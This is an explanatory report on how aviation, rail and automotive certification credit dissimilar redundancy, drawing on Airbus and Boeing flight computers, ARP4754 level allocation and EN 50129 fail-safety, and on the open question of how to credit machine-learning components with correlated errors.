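# Dissimilar Redundancy in Safety Certification and Its Application to Machine-Learning Components

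## Redundancy, shared faults and assurance levels

Dissimilar redundancy means performing one function with two or more channels that differ in design, so that one design error does not make them all fail. A channel is a complete path that can perform or check the safety function, usually made up of a sensor, a computer, its software, and a link to whatever has to move or stop. Builders of aircraft, trains and cars all use the technique and receive certification credit for it when they apply for approval. Certification credit is what an authority lets an applicant claim for a design feature, such as less rigorous development or a lower failure probability.

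Engineers worked this out for hardware and hand-written software. They are much less clear about how to treat a channel trained from data, such as a camera system that finds runways or pedestrians. Much of the disagreement arises because people have different kinds of fault, and different kinds of credit, in mind.

### Two identical computers

An aircraft can carry two identical flight computers, either of which can fly it alone. Parts wear out more or less at random, so if each computer fails once in 10,000 hours on average, both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours.

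A second computer running the same software doesn't protect against a mistake in that software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) describes a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter every time it runs. The program runs correctly 65,535 times, which brings the counter to its maximum value. On the next run, the counter wraps round to zero and the output is wrong. Two identical computers that started together will both produce the wrong output on that run.

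That counter is a systematic fault, an error in requirements, design, code or training that is present in every copy, unlike random hardware wear. When both computers go wrong at once, it is a common-mode failure, which means that several channels fail from one shared cause.

Redundant systems can also fail together for reasons outside their code. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance on airliner systems, lists fires, fluid contamination, lost power supplies and a failed sensor that feeds several systems, alongside mistakes in requirements, design, manufacturing and maintenance. It defines a "single failure" to include any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent. The failure of two redundant computers therefore counts as a single failure unless the applicant shows that they fail independently. The FAA does not allow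 any single failure to cause a catastrophe on an airliner, however unlikely the failure, with a few narrow exceptions.

Manufacturers therefore have reason to make the channels different, and they can vary almost anything about them. A second type of processor guards against a flaw in the first chip's design, and a second compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) guards against a bug in the first compiler. Neither helps if the source code itself is wrong, so a manufacturer may have it written twice, ideally by teams that don't talk to each other.

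The two teams may still work from the same requirements, which Daniels and Tudor think are the weakest part of avionics software. In 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw, partly because its ground spoilers and thrust reversers deployed late. A requirement prevented them from deploying until both main landing gear struts registered weight. Dissimilar computers built to that requirement would all have produced the same delay. Guarding against this kind of shared fault takes different requirements. It sometimes takes different sensors too, because two correct programs that read the same faulty sensor will both give wrong results.

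The second channel also need not do the same job as the first. It can be a monitor, which checks another channel's output and can block or replace it. A monitor can be much simpler than the channel it checks. For example, testing whether a commanded descent is too steep takes less code than planning the descent. A shared fault can still defeat both the monitor and the signal it checks. The FAA gives the example of an intermittent short circuit in the signal's path.

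### Assurance levels

The FAA wants the probability of a catastrophic failure condition, one that would kill more than one person, usually with the loss of the aircraft, to be on the order of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour or less, which is about one in a billion hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this figure comes from a target of less than one accident per ten million hours from all systems together. A typical large aircraft is assumed to have 100 failure conditions that can cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. The limit is $10^{-7}$ for hazardous conditions, the next most severe category, and $10^{-5}$ for major ones.

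For hardware, an engineer can build up to such a figure from the failure rates of the parts. For software, the obvious substitute is to run the program and count failures, but this would take far too long. If a program fails at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of no failure in $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$. To be 95% confident that $\lambda$ is below $10^{-9}$ per hour, that chance has to drop to 5%, which takes about $3/\lambda$, or three billion hours without a failure. That is more than 340,000 years on one machine. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the three-billion-hour figure from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics.

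They also doubt that software has a constant failure rate. A program that mishandles 29 February, started on 1 March 2016, would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day.

Regulators prescribe how rigorously a system must be developed. The FAA reasons that nobody can exhaustively test a complex, integrated system, either because engineers cannot determine all its states or because there are too many tests to run. An applicant can instead develop the system in a disciplined way that catches mistakes, with more discipline where a malfunction would do more harm. An assurance level is the rigour of development that an authority demands of a function or item. Aviation has development assurance levels (DAL) A to E, with A the strictest. Cars have automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) A to D, with D the strictest, and this reversed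 order causes confusion. Rail has safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest.

For airborne software, the standard DO-178C sets out the required rigour as a list of objectives, such as documenting the requirements, tracing them to the code and showing that the tests cover the code. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) counts 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C and 26 at D. Moving from A to B removes two objectives and some of the independent checking, while moving from C to D removes 36 objectives.

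What do all these objectives have to do with one in a billion? Rushby, in *Aircraft Software Certification*, set the counts from an earlier edition of the standard beside the probabilities, from $10^{-3}$ at level D to $10^{-9}$ at level A, and called the connection a conundrum. The 2014 paper proposes an answer. Let $p_{nf}$ be the probability that the software has no serious fault in it, and $p_{F|f}$ the probability that it fails on any one flight if it does have one. The chance of getting through $n$ flights without a failure is then

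$$p_{srv}(n) = p_{nf} + (1 - p_{nf})(1 - p_{F|f})^n$$

As the number of flights grows, the second term shrinks towards zero while the first stays constant. If good development justifies 99% confidence that the software is fault-free, the chance of no failures is at least 99% over any number of flights, including the whole life of the fleet. On this account, assurance supports a degree of belief that the software has no faults, but does not directly establish a failure rate. Rushby and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis to try out on certifiers, but it is a good explanation of why an industry that wants failures to be rare would count objectives.

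### Two kinds of credit

Redundancy can earn an applicant two different things, and they are easy to mix up.

One benefit of dissimilar redundancy is a lower assurance level for each channel. If a function would need the strictest level as a single item, an authority may accept two independent items that each meet a lower level, because two separate developments are unlikely to leave the same mistake in both. This is assurance level reduction, which the car industry calls ASIL decomposition. Aviation has its own rules for how far each item's level may drop. The reduction saves the applicant work and doesn't require anyone to estimate probabilities.

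The other is a multiplied failure probability in the safety calculation. For two channels A and B,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(A\ \text{fails}) \times P(B\ \text{fails} \mid A\ \text{fails})$$

If the channels are independent, the last term is B's own failure probability, and multiplying two moderately small probabilities gives a very small one. In an FAA example, one component has a 1/1000 probability of having already failed unnoticed, and a second then fails at a rate of $10^{-6}$ per flight hour. The product is $10^{-9}$ per flight hour, which equals the target.

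This treatment suits component failures but mostly doesn't suit design errors. With two copies of one program, the last term, the probability that the second fails when the first does, is 1, so the second copy contributes nothing. With two dissimilar programs it is less than 1, but even a little dependence makes joint failure much more likely. Suppose programs A and B each fail on one demand in 100,000. If they are independent, both fail together on one demand in ten billion. If B fails on 1% of the demands on which A fails, both fail together on one demand in ten million, a thousand times as often.

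The FAA defines an "error" as a mistake in requirements, design or implementation, and a "failure" as an occurrence that stops a part from working as intended. Errors can cause failures but do not count as failures. Development assurance addresses errors, while the probability calculation uses failure rates.

Developing software to a given assurance level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate", according to the DO-178C passage that Daniels and Tudor quote. Building software to level C is therefore no basis for calling it a $10^{-5}$ component and multiplying that figure by others, an easy mistake to make because levels and probabilities often appear in neighbouring columns. IEC 61508 leaves more room for statistics on software, which is one of Daniels and Tudor's complaints about it. An authority can grant the lower level without allowing failure probabilities to be multiplied,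 so anyone who says that redundancy "gets credit" should say which they mean.

### Learned components

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. To build a runway detector, for example, developers collect many camera images from landing approaches, and people mark the corners of the runway in each one. A training program then adjusts the numerical parameters of a neural network, often millions of them, until the network's outputs are close to the marks. The developers freeze the parameters and load the result onto the aircraft. No one writes down what a runway looks like at any stage. A pedestrian detector for a car or a train is built the same way from different images.

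Aviation texts call the bounded unit a machine-learning constituent. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), a presentation of the guideline that these two standards bodies are drafting, uses the term for one or more trained models plus the data processing they need to run, treated as a single unit for assurance. The constituent also has an operational design domain, the conditions in which it is specified to work, such as paved runways in daylight with a certain minimum visibility.

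Errors in a machine-learning component differ from coding errors. A coding error is a departure from the specification, and an engineer can remove it by finding and correcting the faulty line. A pedestrian detector specified to find 99.9% of pedestrians can miss one in a thousand and still meet its specification, with no faulty line to find. SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model like any other software, as either correct or incorrect. But they also equate safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error, so a runway detector can be correct software and still fail to detect a runway.

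The usual methods of checking software from the inside provide little assurance either. Engineers can trace conventional code line by line to requirements that people wrote and can read, but they can't do this with a design produced by training, as SAE International and EUROCAE acknowledge. Testing a neural network on one image is enough to execute nearly every line of its code, yet reveals almost nothing about which other images the network will get wrong. Assurance therefore depends more on the data. The 2024 concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists the completeness and representativeness of data sets among the main challenges, along with unintended behaviour and the limits of human comprehension.

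Even so, learned errors are systematic faults. If a frozen detector misses a pedestrian in an image, it will miss that pedestrian every time it processes the image, and so will every copy of it. Duplicating the detector therefore helps as little as duplicating the program with the counter.

Learned components are awkward because their errors also have a rate. Developers can run a detector on 100,000 test images and count the misses. The result resembles a hardware part's failure rate but holds only for conditions like those in the test images. The argument that Rushby and colleagues made for conventional software stops working. Nobody can be 99% confident that a pedestrian detector is free of faults, because it is known to miss some pedestrians. With $p_{nf}$ at zero, their formula loses its protective first term. If one demand in a thousand produces a dangerous miss, the chance of getting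 through a thousand demands without one is about 37%, and it keeps falling as demands accumulate.

A second channel is the natural remedy, but its value depends on whether it goes wrong at the same time as the first. Two channels have correlated errors when they make errors on the same inputs more often than they would if their errors were independent. Two detectors from different companies may share no code and still both fail to detect the runway when the sun is low.

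*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes a system that uses neural networks to recognise which device is plugged into an aircraft computer from the device's electrical behaviour, so that the computer can run the cabin's emergency lights. If the system recognises nothing, the emergency lights stay off, which the paper classes as hazardous. If it mistakes another device for a light, it could start a fire, which is catastrophic. The paper concludes that emergency lighting must not fail from a common cause and that parts of the system need dissimilar redundancy.

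The rules on how much certification credit such a design would receive are still being written. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the working group's machine-learning guideline as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that, as of September 2026, the agency had not yet responded to the comments on them.

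An applicant might pair a learned detector with a second channel of a different design, then ask for a lower assurance level or for permission to multiply the two channels' failure probabilities. The authority would have to decide whether to refuse for now, agree only if the second channel is conventionally engineered, or agree even if both channels were trained on data.

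## How aviation credits dissimilar flight computers

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers and electrical wiring replace the cables and pulleys that connect the pilot's controls to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. The computers work throughout the flight. If they all stop, or if they move the elevators (the tail surfaces that tilt the nose up or down) the wrong way, the aircraft can crash.

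The people who build these systems argue that careful development removes nearly all design errors, but that nobody can show it has removed them all. In their view, a second computer with a different processor, different software and a simpler job is unlikely to contain the same remaining error, so the aircraft can keep flying if the first computer fails. They use this argument to justify a lower assurance level for each computer.

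How good the argument is depends on what differs between the computers. Airbus and Boeing made different choices about this, and authorities certified both.

### Airbus's two types of computer

Airbus reached full fly-by-wire in stages. Concorde had analogue electrical controls with a mechanical back-up. The A310, in the early 1980s, had digital control of its flaps, slats and spoilers, and losing that control would at most increase the crew's workload. Briere, Favre and Traverse (2001) treat the A320 of 1988 as the start of a second generation, in which computers control every surface and must be available in all circumstances.

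Such a system must not send wrong commands, which Airbus engineers call safety, and it must keep working, which they call availability. These requirements conflict, since a computer that shuts down at the first sign of trouble is very safe but not very available. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, describes how Airbus met each requirement with a different kind of redundancy.

Each flight control computer consists of two computers, a command unit and a monitoring unit. The command unit calculates the position a control surface should take, and the monitoring unit checks the command unit. Each has its own processor, memory, power supply and software. If their results differ significantly, the unit that detects the problem opens relays that disconnect the whole computer from the rest of the aircraft. The monitoring unit can also switch the actuator, the device that moves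 the surface, to standby. There is no need to determine which unit is right, because another computer is ready to take over.

Airbus installs several of these computers for availability. On the A340-600, a primary computer called PRIM1 normally controls pitch. If PRIM1 or one of its actuators fails, PRIM2 takes over, followed by the secondary computers SEC1 and SEC2, in that order. Any one of the four can control the aircraft. Three would meet the safety objectives, and the fourth lets an airline take off with one computer broken.

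If all four were the same, a single design error might disable them one after another, because the input that made PRIM1 fail would still be there when PRIM2 took over. Airbus therefore used different processors, code-generation tools and specifications for the primary and secondary computers. A secondary computer lacks some of the primary's functions, such as the flight envelope protections that keep the pilot from stalling or overstressing the aircraft, and its control laws don't have to make the flight as comfortable for passengers. Traverse and colleagues consider it more robust because it is simpler. Using different specifications also gives some protection against mistakes in the requirements.

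The differences have changed over the years. Yeh (2016), in *Airbus Fly-By-Wire Computers*, a Boeing engineer's survey of the competitor's designs, lists these processors:

| Aircraft | Primary computers | Secondary computers |
|---|---|---|
| A320 | Motorola 68010 | Intel 80186 |
| A330 and A340 | Intel 80386 | Intel 80286 |
| A340-500 and A340-600 | Intel 486 | SHARC |
| A380 | PowerPC 755 | SHARC |

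On the A330 and early A340, both processors came from the same Intel family, so the hardware was less dissimilar than on the A320. The programming methods varied more. A tool generated the primary computers' code, while people wrote the secondary computers' code by hand. The command units used assembler, a language close to machine instructions, while the monitoring units used PL/M in the primary computers and Pascal in the secondary ones. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, 2004), the slides for an earlier talk, describes four different pieces of software, one for each kind of unit in each kind of computer.

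The two units inside one computer have basically the same hardware design and differ only in their software. When the two units in a primary computer disagree, it disconnects itself and a secondary computer takes over. If a flaw in the processor made both units wrong in the same way, they would go on agreeing and the secondary computer would not take over. Different software makes this unlikely but can't rule it out. The dissimilarity between primary and secondary computers therefore mainly improves availability, which is also how Traverse and colleagues describe it. They cite two flights on which hardware problems disabled every primary computer. Since neither problem was a software error, these flights are better evidence for different hardware than for different software.

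Keeping the hardware different has become harder. Airbus used to let the two design teams choose their electronic components independently. As the number of suppliers fell, the teams became more likely to pick some of the same parts. Airbus now has them meet and agree to choose different ones, which Traverse and colleagues call moving from "random" dissimilarity to a managed one. The teams therefore have to talk to each other to keep their components different, even though people often treat keeping teams apart as the way to get dissimilar products.

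Airbus developed the system, its software and its electronic hardware to level A, and did not use the dissimilarity to justify less rigorous development. Its engineers thought that level A development alone gave a level of safety compatible with the objectives, and they describe the dissimilar computers as an additional protection. The best-known dissimilar flight control system is therefore good evidence that experienced engineers value dissimilarity, but we can learn little from it about whether two channels developed to lower levels would be as safe.

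Airbus also fits a last back-up in case every computer stops. On the A320 this is a mechanical linkage to the rudder and the horizontal stabiliser, the larger surface that carries the elevators. On the A380 it is mostly electrical. The crew can use it to keep the aircraft flying while they restore the computers. Airbus expects the need for it to be extremely improbable, and according to the 2004 slides, the back-up gets no credit for certification.

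### Boeing's nine lanes

The Boeing 777 entered service in 1995 with three primary flight computers, each containing three computing lanes. Bartley (2001) describes their voting scheme in *Boeing B-777*. All three lanes in a computer calculate the same commands. One lane transmits them, and the other two flag it as failed if its output is wrong. Each computer then compares its command with those of the other two and sends out the middle value, which excludes a single outlier. If the three commands are 4.0, 4.1 and 15 degrees of elevator, the actuators get 4.1.

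Airlines may fly a 777 for ten days with two failed lanes, if they are in different computers, or for one day with a whole computer not working.

All nine lanes do the same calculation, and in that sense they are identical, as Bartley calls them. Boeing put a different make of processor in each of a computer's three lanes, which also meant using a different compiler for each. A flaw in one chip or compiler should therefore affect one lane in each computer, and the other two should outvote it.

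The source code is the same in every lane. Boeing originally planned to vary it too, and there are two accounts of why the company changed its mind.

The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995) reports that the supplier, GEC-Avionics, started with three separate programming teams, so that a bug in one team's program would be unlikely to appear in the other two. According to an anonymous source close to the company, the teams kept asking Boeing to clarify its specifications. This slowed the work until Boeing decided to have one team write a single program for all three computers.

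Yeh, who worked on the 777's computers, gave a more principled reason in a 1998 paper, quoted in a pilots' forum post by Bernd. In Boeing's experience, errors came most often from basic requirements that were wrong or misunderstood. Programmers can catch many of these mistakes by staying in close contact with the engineers who write the requirements, but separate teams have to give up much of that contact to stay independent. Yeh also cited university experiments in which independently written programs contained similar errors.

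The two accounts are consistent. The requests that delayed the programming teams were probably the same kind of conversation that Yeh thought prevented errors. Yeh saw in them a reason to prefer one well-understood program, while the newspaper's source saw a schedule problem. Yeh had an interest in defending the decision, and a single program was certainly cheaper, but his argument is still a good one. On early test flights, for example, the 777's computers shut off rudder control because the programmers had not anticipated how far the tail would flex. Two more teams working from the same information could easily have made the same mistake.

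Because all nine lanes run the same program, an error in its source code would make them all calculate the same wrong command, and voting would not catch it. The 777 protects against this with four mainly analogue units, called actuator control electronics, which sit between the flight computers and the actuators. In what Boeing calls direct mode, these units bypass the flight computers and pass on the pilot's inputs. Cables also run from the cockpit to two of the spoiler panels and to the stabiliser. The 777 therefore has a dissimilar backup for its software, but a much simpler one than Airbus's secondary computers. If the software produced a plausible but wrong command in every lane, the pilot might have to notice it and select direct mode.

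### From a hazard to a pair of levels

Manufacturers claim a lower assurance level through ARP4754, the guideline for developing aircraft and systems, which EUROCAE publishes in Europe as ED-79. The current edition is ARP4754B. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) explains it further and contains recommendations but no regulatory requirements.

The process starts from a failure condition and works down to the parts that could cause it. For example, a command that drives the elevators fully down in flight is catastrophic if nothing stops it.

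The applicant next works out which combinations of errors could produce that result. In the guideline, each combination is a functional failure set, and the parts in it are its members. Suppose the aircraft has one computer, with a command unit and a monitor that can disconnect it. The elevators go fully down only if the command unit gives the wrong order and the monitor fails to block it, so the set has two members. Without a monitor, the command unit would be the only member.

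The applicant must then show that the members are independent in two respects. Functional independence means that the members perform different functions, with different requirements, so that one mistaken requirement doesn't defeat both. Item development independence means that the members' hardware and software were developed separately enough that one coding or design mistake is unlikely to appear in both. A pair can have one kind without the other. For example, if separate teams write two programs from the same specification, the programs have item development independence but not functional independence.

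Only then can the applicant assign levels. Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, gives a simplified version of the table in the previous edition, ARP4754A:

| Severity of the failure condition | One member alone | Two members, unequal levels | Two members, equal levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | A, and no lower than C | B and B |
| Hazardous | B | B, and no lower than D | C and C |
| Major | C | C, and whatever its own effects require | D and D |

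For the elevator example, the applicant can develop the command unit to level A and the monitor to level C, or develop both to level B. Sets can have more than two members, and the aerospace company Thales gave A-C-C and B-B-C-C as other combinations that the guideline accepts for catastrophic conditions. But an applicant can't make up for low levels by adding channels, so five independent level D monitors could not replace one at level C.

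Each member must also meet whatever level its own errors would require. Suppose the monitor has a bug that makes it disconnect a computer that is working properly. If another computer takes over smoothly, the effect may be minor, and level C is more than enough. But if the aircraft has four computers, all with the same monitor, the bug could disconnect all four, and the aircraft would lose control of its elevators. That failure condition is also catastrophic, and the monitor design is its only member, so the monitor would need level A. To keep it at level C, the applicant would need another way of controlling the aircraft that doesn't depend on that monitor, such as a second type of computer.

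The same reasoning applies when independence fails. Suppose the applicant has developed both units to level B, then discovers that their software shares a mathematical library. An error in the library could produce a wrong command and also prevent the monitor from detecting it. The library is therefore a single member that can cause a catastrophe, but it has been developed only to level B. The applicant can redevelop the library to level A or give one of the units a different library. The rest of the software can stay at level B if it is still independent. If the units share a specification, it must be developed to level A, even though the two programs may still qualify for lower levels.

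The reduction removes only a few DO-178C objectives. By Rushby and colleagues' count, two programs at level A have 142 objectives between them, two at level B have 138, and one at A with one at C has 133. A single program at level A has 71. These counts are a crude measure, because some objectives take far more work than others and the lower levels also need less independent checking. But they suggest that nobody would build a second channel just to get the lower level, though the reduction makes one somewhat cheaper for a manufacturer that wants it anyway.

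The credit also applies only to the assignment of the level. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), a program assigned level B should satisfy every level B objective. An applicant following DO-178C can't skip some of the tests because a different program is available as a backup. EASA lets applicants propose another method if it gives equivalent safety.

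None of this changes the separate probability calculation for hardware failures.

### Checking for what the channels share

Almost everything in this process depends on the claim that the members are independent, which the applicant checks through common-mode analysis. For each combination of failures that the safety case treats as independent, the applicant looks for anything that could cause all of them at once.

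Multiple-version dissimilar software is the aviation term for two or more programs that perform the same function but differ in design. A faulty compiler that translates both versions may put the same fault in each. Pothon applies a strict standard to development tools, counting two as dissimilar only if their developers have taken measures to prevent both from making the same error on the same input. The tools can't share code libraries, and even writing them in the same programming language may disqualify them, because they would then share a compiler or interpreter. The guidance that Pothon quotes suggests separate development staff or a different technical approach, such as using one mathematical method to find an answer and another to check it.

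Pothon also concludes that the rule letting a manufacturer use two lower-level airborne programs in place of one higher-level program doesn't apply directly to tools. Two dissimilar programs both run on the aircraft, so one can compensate for an error in the other during flight. With two code generators, only one version of the code is used in flight. The second tool can help someone find an error before delivery, but it can't help the aircraft tolerate one afterwards. An industry forum discussed the question but dropped it because its members disagreed so much.

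The analysis also has to cover the data that the channels receive, such as airspeed. Airbus aircraft have three units that supply air data and measure the aircraft's motion. If only one remains, the computers check it against other sources, including an accelerometer. If all three are lost, the computers fall back on a simple control law that depends mainly on the positions of the pilot's stick, the flaps and the slats. The 777 has three radio altimeters and uses the middle reading. If one fails and the other two differ by more than a set amount, the flight computers discard both readings.

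Channels can also interfere with each other. At one point during the 777's development, Boeing could not run all three flight computers together without crashing the data bus, the shared wiring over which the aircraft's computers communicate. The Seattle Times points out that one computer was enough to fly the aircraft, but that losing the other two left no safety margin. Making the three computers more dissimilar would not necessarily have helped, because the problem came from sharing the bus.

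Finally, a bursting engine can throw out fragments that cut through several systems at once, and heat or vibration can affect every box in a compartment. Airbus tests its equipment against such conditions and separates it physically. The 2004 slides show the computers in three separate groups, each with one primary and one secondary computer. Damage in one place would then disable one computer of each type. If Airbus had grouped the computers by type instead, the same damage could have disabled every computer of one type and left the aircraft relying on a single design.

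An applicant can work through all of these and document the answers, but the result is a judgement that two members either are or aren't independent enough. The table has no intermediate setting for partly independent members, although most real pairs share something.

### How far authorities trust assurance alone

A manufacturer doesn't have to build dissimilar computers. Traverse and colleagues found no clear requirement for a design to tolerate its own errors, unless the applicant wants to reduce its development assurance effort. Running the same level A program in every computer is formally acceptable.

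Some of the people who certify aircraft have openly acknowledged how little development assurance establishes. Mike DeWalt was the FAA's national software expert when the agency approved the 777. "To say the software is safe, I cannot tell you that," DeWalt told The Seattle Times, and could confirm only that its development had followed the FAA's procedures. DeWalt also considered the aircraft's development and certification routine, so the remark applies to development assurance in general. This limitation is a good reason to have a backup for a level A program, such as the 777's direct mode.

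EASA later proposed adding a row to its guidance on airliner systems that would set an assurance level for each failure severity, with A for catastrophic, B for hazardous and so on. It also proposed treating the achievement of that level as a safety objective. In replies published in EASA's *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017), Thales feared that readers would think the row prohibited combinations of levels such as B, B, C, C. Airbus objected that assigning a level is not a safety objective and called the idea brand new.

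EASA withdrew the proposal as too controversial for a routine update. It also accepted the two companies' rewording of the draft's statement that system architecture "may be considered" when assigning levels. The new text says that "credit can be taken from system architecture", and gives functional independence and item development independence as examples. The companies evidently wanted to keep this option open, even though Airbus had developed its own flight control computers to level A throughout.

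EASA kept its view of what the levels are for, telling Airbus that, for development errors, "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the development process, such as level A. This is close to the interpretation Rushby and colleagues proposed, in which assurance supports a belief that serious faults are absent.

Another commenter, identified as UoY, had several times seen organisations mistake an assurance level for a failure rate. These organisations read the rule as a single probability target, and after doing the work for an assurance level, they want to know how much credit towards the target that work gives them.

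EASA is more comfortable with parts that engineers can test completely. It agrees that a component such as a servo valve may deserve the same confidence as a level A item if testing and analysis fully cover its requirements and possible failures. This favours pairing a flight computer with a simple device, such as a mechanical linkage or a basic analogue circuit, because the device differs from the computer in nearly every respect and engineers can often check all of its behaviour. Credit for two complex programs has to rest on weaker evidence that two groups of people probably didn't make the same mistake.

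Pascal Traverse, one of the designers of the Airbus system, has since considered which levels AI in the cockpit might need. *The Past Shapes the Future* (Traverse, 2026), a set of slides for a talk in May 2026, suggests level C for an adviser that helps the crew with documents and radio messages. A virtual co-pilot that could take over from incapacitated pilots and land the aircraft might need level B, and so might a system that invents a way out of an emergency. Traverse put a question mark after each level and wrote "Vote?" beside the virtual co-pilot.

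## How rail and automotive standards credit redundancy

An aircraft with a failed flight computer has to keep flying, so it needs another computer that works. A train can usually stop instead, and the signalling keeps other trains off the track where it stands. Railway engineers can therefore design equipment to stop trains whenever something looks wrong, and most of their approach to redundancy follows from this.

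Stopping a train can also be dangerous. A burning train in a tunnel should continue to the next station if it can, and passengers stuck in a hot carriage for hours may force the doors and walk along the track. If the equipment stops trains too often, staff have to move them under manual procedures that offer less protection. But a railway can plan for these dangers and still use stopping as a fallback, which an aircraft at cruising altitude can't do.

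### Three routes to fail-safety

NEN's *Railway applications* (2018) is the Dutch printing of EN 50129, the European standard for signalling electronics. It links each SIL to a tolerable rate of dangerous failures. SIL 4 covers functions whose tolerable rate is between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-8}$ per hour, and the rates rise tenfold with each step down to SIL 1. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, the system must also stay safe after any single hardware fault that engineers recognise as possible. This is fail-safety, and a supplier can achieve it in three ways. (A new edition will fully replace the 2018 one by the end of May 2029. BSI's *Railway Application* (2026), the British printing, lists the significant changes, and none of them is to the annex on fail-safety.)

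Inherent fail-safety relies on a single item whose credible failures are all harmless. The usual example is a signalling relay, an electrically operated switch whose contacts drop open under gravity when the current stops. A broken wire or a flat battery therefore turns the signal red, just as a train on the line would. Shook (1986), in *Microprocessors in Fail Safe Systems*, wrote that North American signalling had mostly relied on such relays, while European engineers tended to use ordinary relays that were not fail-safe by themselves. A microprocessor is poorly suited to this approach because engineers struggle to predict all the ways it could fail.

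Composite fail-safety requires at least two independent items to agree before anything potentially dangerous can happen. In a two-out-of-two system, two computers read the same information about which tracks are occupied, and a signal turns green only if both calculate that it can. If one computer fails and wrongly outputs green, the other prevents the change, and the system shuts down with the signal at red without having to determine which computer was right. Airbus's command and monitoring units compare results similarly, but the aircraft also needs another computer ready to take over.

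The second computer could still break in the same direction before the system has dealt with the first fault. If each computer fails dangerously at a rate $\lambda$, and the system takes a time $T$ to detect a fault and enforce the safe state, the rate at which both fail is roughly

$$\lambda_{\text{both}} \approx 2\lambda^2T$$

This assumes that $\lambda T$ is small and that nothing makes both computers fail together. In an example from EN 50129, each computer fails once in 10,000 hours. If the system deals with every fault within an hour, the combined rate is $2\times10^{-8}$ per hour, just above the SIL 4 range. If a fault can stay hidden for 1,000 hours, until a maintenance visit, the rate is about $10^{-5}$, only ten times lower than for one computer. Detecting and acting on faults within a second would bring it below $10^{-11}$. A second computer therefore adds very little protection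 unless something compares the two often.

A two-out-of-two system is safe but stops the trains whenever either computer breaks. A two-out-of-three system keeps them running. Any two computers that agree can set the signal, and the system disconnects the one that disagrees. The remaining two then work as a two-out-of-two system until someone repairs the disconnected one. Adding the third computer makes the system slightly less safe, because three pairs of computers could fail together instead of one. A German rule that NEN reproduces gives a two-out-of-three system half as long to deal with a fault as a two-out-of-two system.

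In reactive fail-safety, one item performs a function, and an independent item checks it and quickly stops it if it goes wrong. The output may be wrong briefly, so the checker has to stop it before the error can cause harm. For example, if a computer controls a relay that takes more than 100 milliseconds to respond, a checker that cuts the computer's output within 100 milliseconds can prevent the relay from moving.

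All three methods deal with random hardware faults. But if two identical computers run the same faulty program, both will command a green signal and the vote will pass.

### When rail accepts a lower SIL

Under EN 50129, identical computers in a two-out-of-two system must each meet the full SIL of the function they perform, so a supplier can't build a SIL 4 system from two copies of a SIL 2 program. The supplier can still count the redundancy when calculating the rate of random hardware failures, because that calculation requires only that the computers' random faults be independent.

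To get a lower SIL for each part, the supplier must divide the job between functions that are also independent with respect to systematic faults. Each must be able to prevent the hazard without relying on the other's output. They must use different functional approaches or technology, and the supplier must look for anything that could make both fail. If either fails, the system must detect the failure and enforce a safe state in time.

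The barriers and warning lights at a level crossing are two such functions. Either can keep people off the track, though not equally well. Calculating how a train should brake and sending the brake command are not independent in this sense, because the train needs both. Two systems are also not independent if one gets its data from the other. If train-detection equipment wrongly reports that a track is empty, a second system that uses the report will be wrong too. The supplier then has to add the two failure rates rather than multiply them.

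Even after a valid split, the original SIL still applies to the risk analysis and requirements from before the split, and to the integration and validation of the whole system afterwards. It also applies to any device that compares the two results, because an error in the comparison could defeat both functions. The supplier does not need a comparator if each function can apply the brakes independently.

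A rail supplier derives the lower levels from failure rates, dividing the original tolerable rate between the functions and looking up the SIL for each function's share. This calculation can make the combined system look extremely safe. Suppose two functions each fail dangerously at $5\times10^{-7}$ per hour, which is in the SIL 2 range, and the system deals with faults within an hour. The formula gives a combined rate of $5\times10^{-13}$ per hour, some 2,000 times below the strictest end of the SIL 4 range. But the formula describes random faults, and EN 50129 itself states that quantifying systematic faults isn't feasible. The case for a lower SIL therefore depends mainly on how different the two functions are, which the calculation can't establish. The calculation also makes it particularly easy in rail to confuse the two kinds of credit, a lower level and a multiplied probability.

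### Diverse programming as one option

*Railway Applications* (2023), or EN 50716, is the rail software standard from CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards. It replaced EN 50128 in November 2023 and grades techniques for each SIL. Diverse programming, in which developers implement one specification several times in different ways, is "recommended" at SIL 1 and SIL 2 and "highly recommended" at SIL 3 and SIL 4.

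Suppliers can omit diverse programming at SIL 3 and SIL 4, even though it is "highly recommended" at those levels. There are two approved combinations of techniques. Both include defensive programming (code that checks its own inputs and intermediate values), fully defined interfaces and a structured design method. One combination adds diverse programming, and the other adds error-detecting codes. Each also needs one more technique from a short list. The assessor has to accept either combination if the supplier applies it correctly, so a supplier can use error-detecting codes and write only one version of SIL 4 software.

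CENELEC also warns in its description of diverse programming that different versions fail on the same inputs too often, even when they use different algorithms, and that there is no effective way to measure how diverse they are. It mentions solving the problem in functionally different ways, but there is no effective way to measure that diversity either. The high grade is probably best understood as a judgement that diversity tends to help, by an unknown amount.

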